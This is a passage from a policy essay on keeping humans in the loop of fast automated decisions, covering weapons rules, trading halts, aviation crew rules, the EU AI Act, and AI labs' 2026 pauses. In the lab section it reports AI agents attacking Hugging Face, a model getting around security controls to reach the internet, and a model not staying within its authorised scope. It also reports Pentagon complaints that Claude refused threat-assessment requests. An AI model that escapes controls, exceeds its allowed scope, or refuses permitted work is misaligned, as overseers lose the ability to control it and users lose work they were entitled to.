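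Target lists are the most troubling case, because there the distinction between strategic and individual decisions can excuse too much. The +972 report says that commanders fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill, up to 15 or 20 in the early weeks. The army says that it assesses each strike individually. If the report is correct, people made the strategic decision at their own pace, and thousands of individual choices followed from it with little thought. Whoever holds the strategic authority, somebody still needs to check whether the machine is wrong about each person on the list.

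How much a side loses by waiting and whether it can undo a mistake predict where the human pause will last better than the length of a plan does. Waiting to fire an interceptor risks an immediate loss, and interceptors usually hit machines, so people have given up the pause. With a list of suspects, a side often loses little by waiting and can't undo a mistake, so the case for an unhurried review is strong. Armed forces nevertheless seem to shorten these reviews, because the mistakes harm the other side's civilians.

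### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. For a drone swarm, a commander's decision to launch it over a certain area for an hour might be enough.

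The directive controls weapons mainly through slower reviews of whole systems. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get more instructions. A jammed drone can't contact its operators, so on a strict reading it would have to stop the attack unless their intentions already covered the loss of the link.

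Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One is supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks by firing at objects rather than people. The deadline argument is strongest for these. Another is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected and include most drones with a locked target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although two automated cyber forces could escalate faster than any drones.

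Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the 2023 directive the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought it showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both judgements are fair, because the directive makes it harder to introduce a carelessly developed weapon but sets no minimum time for anyone to think before a strike.

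In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, review it every year, and adopt AI faster in general. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS, so the public text was still the one from 2023.

The memo keeps responsibility with commanders and asks for AI that is reliable and controllable. Some senior officers want that too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, said that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to the AP story in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

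Other changes speed up the slower reviews. A September memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of these systems should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the systems in the field, and delay can kill soldiers under drone attack. But when a refusal takes more paperwork than an approval, officials will tend to approve doubtful cases.

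The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, out of more than 300, about how they follow the Pentagon's guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but errors in a weapon that nobody monitors take a long time to detect.

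### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a rule. In September 2026, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS.

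The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters). Russian procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of several formal meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

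The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a concrete result, but Human Rights Watch said governments were putting the problem off. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying that the path to a binding agreement is "still open". The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

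### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew into a sharp argument over the human role in weapons. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, while Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

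Anthropic says it limits the use of its models in weapons because current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the opinion site PJ Media, sets out this argument along with the Pentagon's concern that commanders couldn't be sure the software would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The Pentagon pointed to cases where Claude had refused requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material about violence. It also objected on principle to a private vendor deciding how the armed forces may use what they have bought.

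Both reasons have merit. Putting a general-purpose language model in sole charge of a missile would be dangerous even if it were right 99 times in 100. And a commander who plans around a tool that may refuse in the middle of an operation risks soldiers' lives. Elected governments, rather than companies, normally set the limits on military force, though that argument is weaker when the government hasn't set a clear limit.

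The courts divided over the government's response. Neither had to decide whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a broader law. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" in the law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was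 considering further review.

To prevent a repeat, the June memorandum says that no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with limited exceptions. In its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations says that many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute. A supplier that wants to keep a person in the loop can still decline to sell, but it will find it harder to sell with that condition.

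The Pentagon and Anthropic are closer in their public positions on the weapons than their lawsuits suggest. The Pentagon says its AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself, and Anthropic objects to current models doing so but leaves open the possibility for better ones. They disagree about who decides when a machine is reliable enough. If a vendor decides, a company that voters didn't choose can restrict their armed forces. If the Pentagon decides alone, the decision is made by an institution under orders to move faster. Three of ten project officials there couldn't tell the auditors whether anyone would be watching the system once it was in use.

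## Whether laws and agreements can keep the limit in place

The two firms that each expected to lose $1 million by dropping review would both have gained from a rule requiring it. Regulators have written industry-wide rules for share trading and commercial flying, where people have worked beside fast machines for decades, and governments are now writing them for AI.

### Share trading: halts, delays and batches

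The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a program working as instructed. According to the joint report of the SEC and the US futures regulator, a mutual fund company set the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The five-second halt that helped end the fall was too short for anyone to investigate the cause, so it probably worked by breaking the cycle of programs responding to one another.

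American stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, which they introduced after the crash of October 1987. In 2010, these halted trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, and it fell by about 9 per cent at worst. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and tied them to the S&P 500:

| Fall from the previous day's close | What exchanges do |
|---|---|
| 7% | Halt for 15 minutes |
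| 13% | Halt for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Close for the rest of the day |

The two shorter halts don't apply after 3.25 pm. Under a separate rule, trading in a large company's shares stops for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5 per cent above or below its recent average.

A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news and change their programs' instructions. Exchanges used the halt for a 7 per cent fall four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. These halts have lasted because every exchange stops at once, so none loses business to another by stopping. Software also applies the rule, so no one has to take the risk of ordering a halt. But a badly designed halt can fail quickly. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 per cent fall and a full close at 7 per cent. The market hit both on the first day, and again three days later, when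 trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the system. Traders who expected the market to close had a reason to sell first.

Other limits act on the race for speed. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. That gives the exchange time to update some of its prices before a faster trader can exploit the old ones. A person could not react in that time, which is about 700 times shorter than a quarter of a second. IEX has kept the delay but has only a few per cent of the market. NYSE American, a rival exchange, copied it in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

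The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the race for speed among trading firms is wasteful. Suppose ten equally fast firms are trading a share, and one has offered to sell it at $10. Then news makes the share worth $10.05. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the seller loses the race nine times in ten, and it charges all its customers a little more to cover those losses. Each firm can improve its odds by spending more on speed, but if they all spend equally more, the odds stay the same.

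Budish and his colleagues tested this on two products that both follow the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each one hardly changed. Firms' spending had raised the speed needed to capture that profit without reducing it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time between the two cities by three milliseconds.

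They proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. The seller would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise to about $10.05 and the seller would lose almost nothing. A firm that was 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news in the last 100 microseconds of each interval, which is a thousandth of the interval.

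No major American exchange has switched to this system. In later work with Robin Lee, Budish and Shim attributed this to the money exchanges make by selling fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch trading with continuous trading in 2020. A good design doesn't spread by itself when the businesses that would have to adopt it profit from the race for speed.

None of these rules restored human review of individual trades. Finance kept a few emergency halts at a human pace, an arrangement much like Drexler's division between fast tactics and slow strategy.

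### Aviation: the second pilot

American and European rules require at least two pilots on airliners. In the 1950s, a long flight might also have had a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but machines gradually took over their jobs. In 1981, a US presidential task force accepted that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. Regulators had let crews shrink until then, but the rule has kept two people in the cockpit for the more than 40 years since.

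The next proposed cut concerns long flights, which carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. Airlines could manage with two if one flew alone during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of such flights, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published in 2025. It concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that they would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot would have to leave the controls to use the toilet, and might fall ill, doze off or make a mistake with nobody to notice. The resting pilot might need several minutes after waking to think clearly, which would lengthen the detection delay.

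Three things help explain why this rule has held. An inspector can check it by counting. Any airline that flies to many countries faces much the same rule as its competitors. And a crash badly hurts both the airline and the pilots on board.

The fourth reason is that a second pilot doesn't slow the aircraft down. Suppose the extra pilot on a ten-hour flight costs $3,000 and there are 300 passengers. That is $10 a ticket, and it will still be about $10 when the autopilot is a hundred times better. A human reviewer in a software company holds work back more each time AI improves, so the pressure to cut review keeps growing, unlike the pressure to cut the second pilot. In aviation, the pressure comes from pay and recruitment, and aircraft makers can ask again to drop the second pilot when they have a better cockpit.

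Checking that a plane has two pilots doesn't show that they are paying attention. In October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 had the two pilots the rule required, but both were busy with their laptops and flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination, without answering controllers for over an hour. The plane landed safely.

### What the AI laws require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and border control. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people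 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a person's presence, but most of it describes what that person must be able to do. Only one provision plainly requires a system's output to wait for human review. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Elsewhere, an organisation could have a trained overseer with a stop button who approves 400 recommendations a day, because Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that the overseer must catch.

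McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, complains that nobody says how to carry out the duty of human oversight, how to enforce it, or who exactly the human is. She notes that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read and grade its models' answers, and that it reportedly fired several of them for having AI do the work. She slightly overstates the enforcement problem, because the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But fines only deter if inspectors can find the violation. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €1 billion saves €2 million by letting its overseers rubber-stamp the AI's work, and has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. The largest possible fine is €30 million, so the expected fine is at most €1.5 million, which is less than the firm saves.

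The duties also haven't started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that came into force in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a fair reason, since firms can't easily follow unfinished standards. The lack of standards also fits McClune's complaint that nobody has settled what oversight means in practice.

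California's law is narrower. In 2026, the state banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire somebody, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated management. The ban applies only when AI decides alone, so an employee may be no better off if a manager clicks through 50 recommended dismissals in an hour, spending an average of 72 seconds on each.

The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes by itself. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. So courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally took part, but only after somebody has lost their income, found a lawyer and obtained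 records of how the company made the decision.

A law that applies only where a machine decides alone can also encourage firms to add a person who has no real say. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but only of tools that largely replace an employer's own judgement. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers there, found that 18 had posted an audit. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

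### Pledges and pauses at the laboratories

AI companies have so far set their own limits. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing a model if its safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise bound only one company, and it lasted until keeping it threatened to become expensive, as Gwern and Christiano would have predicted.

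In the summer, the companies began to pause anyway. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet, and the company paused most work with its most capable models. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal).

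These pauses are evidence against the view that competition always wins. But they mostly followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies and brought in investigators, so the firms that paused were already being harmed.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

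Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
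2. Companies in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs the government's help, because rivals who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested waivers from antitrust law. That law usually protects customers by making companies compete, but here it makes a shared limit harder to agree on.

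*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, though an endorsement does not require a laboratory to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump. It also quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time without crashing. Regulators can ground airlines, however, whereas the accord that the AI companies signed at the White House at the end of September is voluntary and leaves them to police themselves.

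### Since October: 14 days, or 90

On 30 November, Anthropic gave the first numbers. It will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI improving itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

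A fixed wait is a human speed limit in the strict sense, because its effect grows as the machines get faster. The table shows how long each new model generation would take if no work towards it happened during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
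| 5 days | 19 days | 65 days | 95 days |

The 14-day wait adds 8 per cent to a six-month cycle and nearly quadruples a five-day one. Slowing fast cycles the most is sensible for a rule against runaway progress, but it also gives companies the most to gain from cheating when the rule matters most. With a five-day cycle and a 90-day wait, a company that cheated would move 19 times as fast as rivals that complied.

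In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary version hopelessly weak. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the waits.

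Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic itself decides what separates that research from capabilities work. Products also kept appearing on schedule. But the blogger believes that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. If the essay turned out to be wrong, Amodei would lose some reputation, while a false prospectus could get the company sued, which suggests that legal liability makes a promise more credible.

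Anthropic seems to be using the time for safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. It also reports that smaller experiments continue. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

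Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. He has a point about fixed costs, since a $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but may bankrupt a firm with $10 million. Congress could answer most of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, but smaller models, which users can download and alter, would then be exempt.

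### Anthropic's conditions, and the problem of checking

In June, Anthropic had said it would join a slowdown in which several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. The company argued that if only one laboratory paused, the main result would be a new front-runner. Tech Trenches had called Anthropic's position a pledge it would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. The later delay partly answers that criticism because it doesn't depend on rivals, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

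Compliance is still hard to check. Anthropic notes that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. The chips and electricity used for training also have ordinary uses. Anyone who secretly continues while others stop may take the lead, so the reward for cheating rises with the number of honest participants.

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. The company accepts that such arrangements took decades to build. It does not mention that the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Inspections had stopped in 2001, but checking has to continue even for weapons that people can count.

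Regulators could instead count chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so regulators could track them through the supply chain and build limits into the hardware. This is the most practical idea for checking a large training run, and it could work in countries that would never admit an inspector to a laboratory. It is much less useful for checking what the chips are doing. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so an inspector who measured only the total would have seen almost no change.

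Embedded evaluators could see that difference. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei's plan gives them desks, badges and laptops. They could ask why a job is running and read the answer in the company's own records. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that they would be free to publish their findings, with limited restrictions on confidential material. But finding a problem wouldn't give them the power to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators invited in by a company have less authority than bank supervisors, and the company can presumably ask them to leave.

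Publishing evaluators' findings could also affect the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting teams learn one another's capabilities makes the race safer in some settings and more dangerous in others. Evaluators might do better to report whether a company is keeping its promises without revealing how far ahead it is.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states such as China to build the most powerful AI first, and he supports keeping advanced chips from them. The more the United States and China distrust each other, the harder it will be to place evaluators in each other's laboratories, and NDTV Profit notes that he regards secret non-compliance as a risk that any agreement must address. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer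 than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. Amodei's plan requires less of governments, but it only works if a year or two is enough, and nobody knows whether it is.

Critics doubt Anthropic's motives as well as the mechanics of a slowdown. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The pauses since then are some evidence against Giansiracusa's claim. The blogger thezvi makes a better criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to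 the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices, but to lead it has to stay near the front, which pushes the others to go faster too.

### What makes a limit last

The limits that have held apply to all the serious competitors, are easy to check, and have consequences for any firm that breaks them.

| Limit | Binds all rivals? | Easy to check? | Does the violator suffer? | Result so far |
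|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Yes | Yes, software applies them | Hard to violate | Held since 1988, with changes |
| IEX's delay | No | Yes | Not applicable | Survives with a small market share |
| Two pilots | Nearly all | Yes, by counting | Yes, in a crash | Held for over 40 years |
| EU human oversight | Within the EU | Presence yes, attention no | Only if caught | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
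| Laboratory pauses | No | Barely | Partly, through scandal and lawsuits | Weeks at a time |

Five cases can't show which feature matters most, and they differ in other ways too, but no single feature seems to be enough without the others. Knight Capital bore its own losses and was careless anyway, which is why a financial regulator also checks. IEX's delay is easy to check but doesn't bind other exchanges, so traders who dislike it go elsewhere. The rules on autonomous weapons are weak on all three features, since states haven't agreed on them, can't inspect each other's software, and mostly harm others when they make mistakes.

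A shared rule also lasts only if the pressure against it stays manageable. Circuit breakers interrupt trading on a few days in a decade, and the second pilot adds a few dollars to a ticket. A rule that makes every AI action wait for a person would cost more each year, and enforcement would have to become stricter to keep up. A wait that applies only to a few large decisions, such as starting to use a new model to build its successor, would be easier to defend.

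In ordinary review, inspectors can easily check whether a person was there, but not whether that person was thinking. Two existing proposals would narrow the gap. Mitchell and colleagues would plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, and Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors ask staff to explain work they approved. Either would give a regulator a number. If European regulators wrote a minimum catch rate into their guidance on Article 14 before December 2027, a firm that employed an overseer just to click "approve" would fail an inspection, and regulators wouldn't have to learn of the problem from a dismissed worker's court case.
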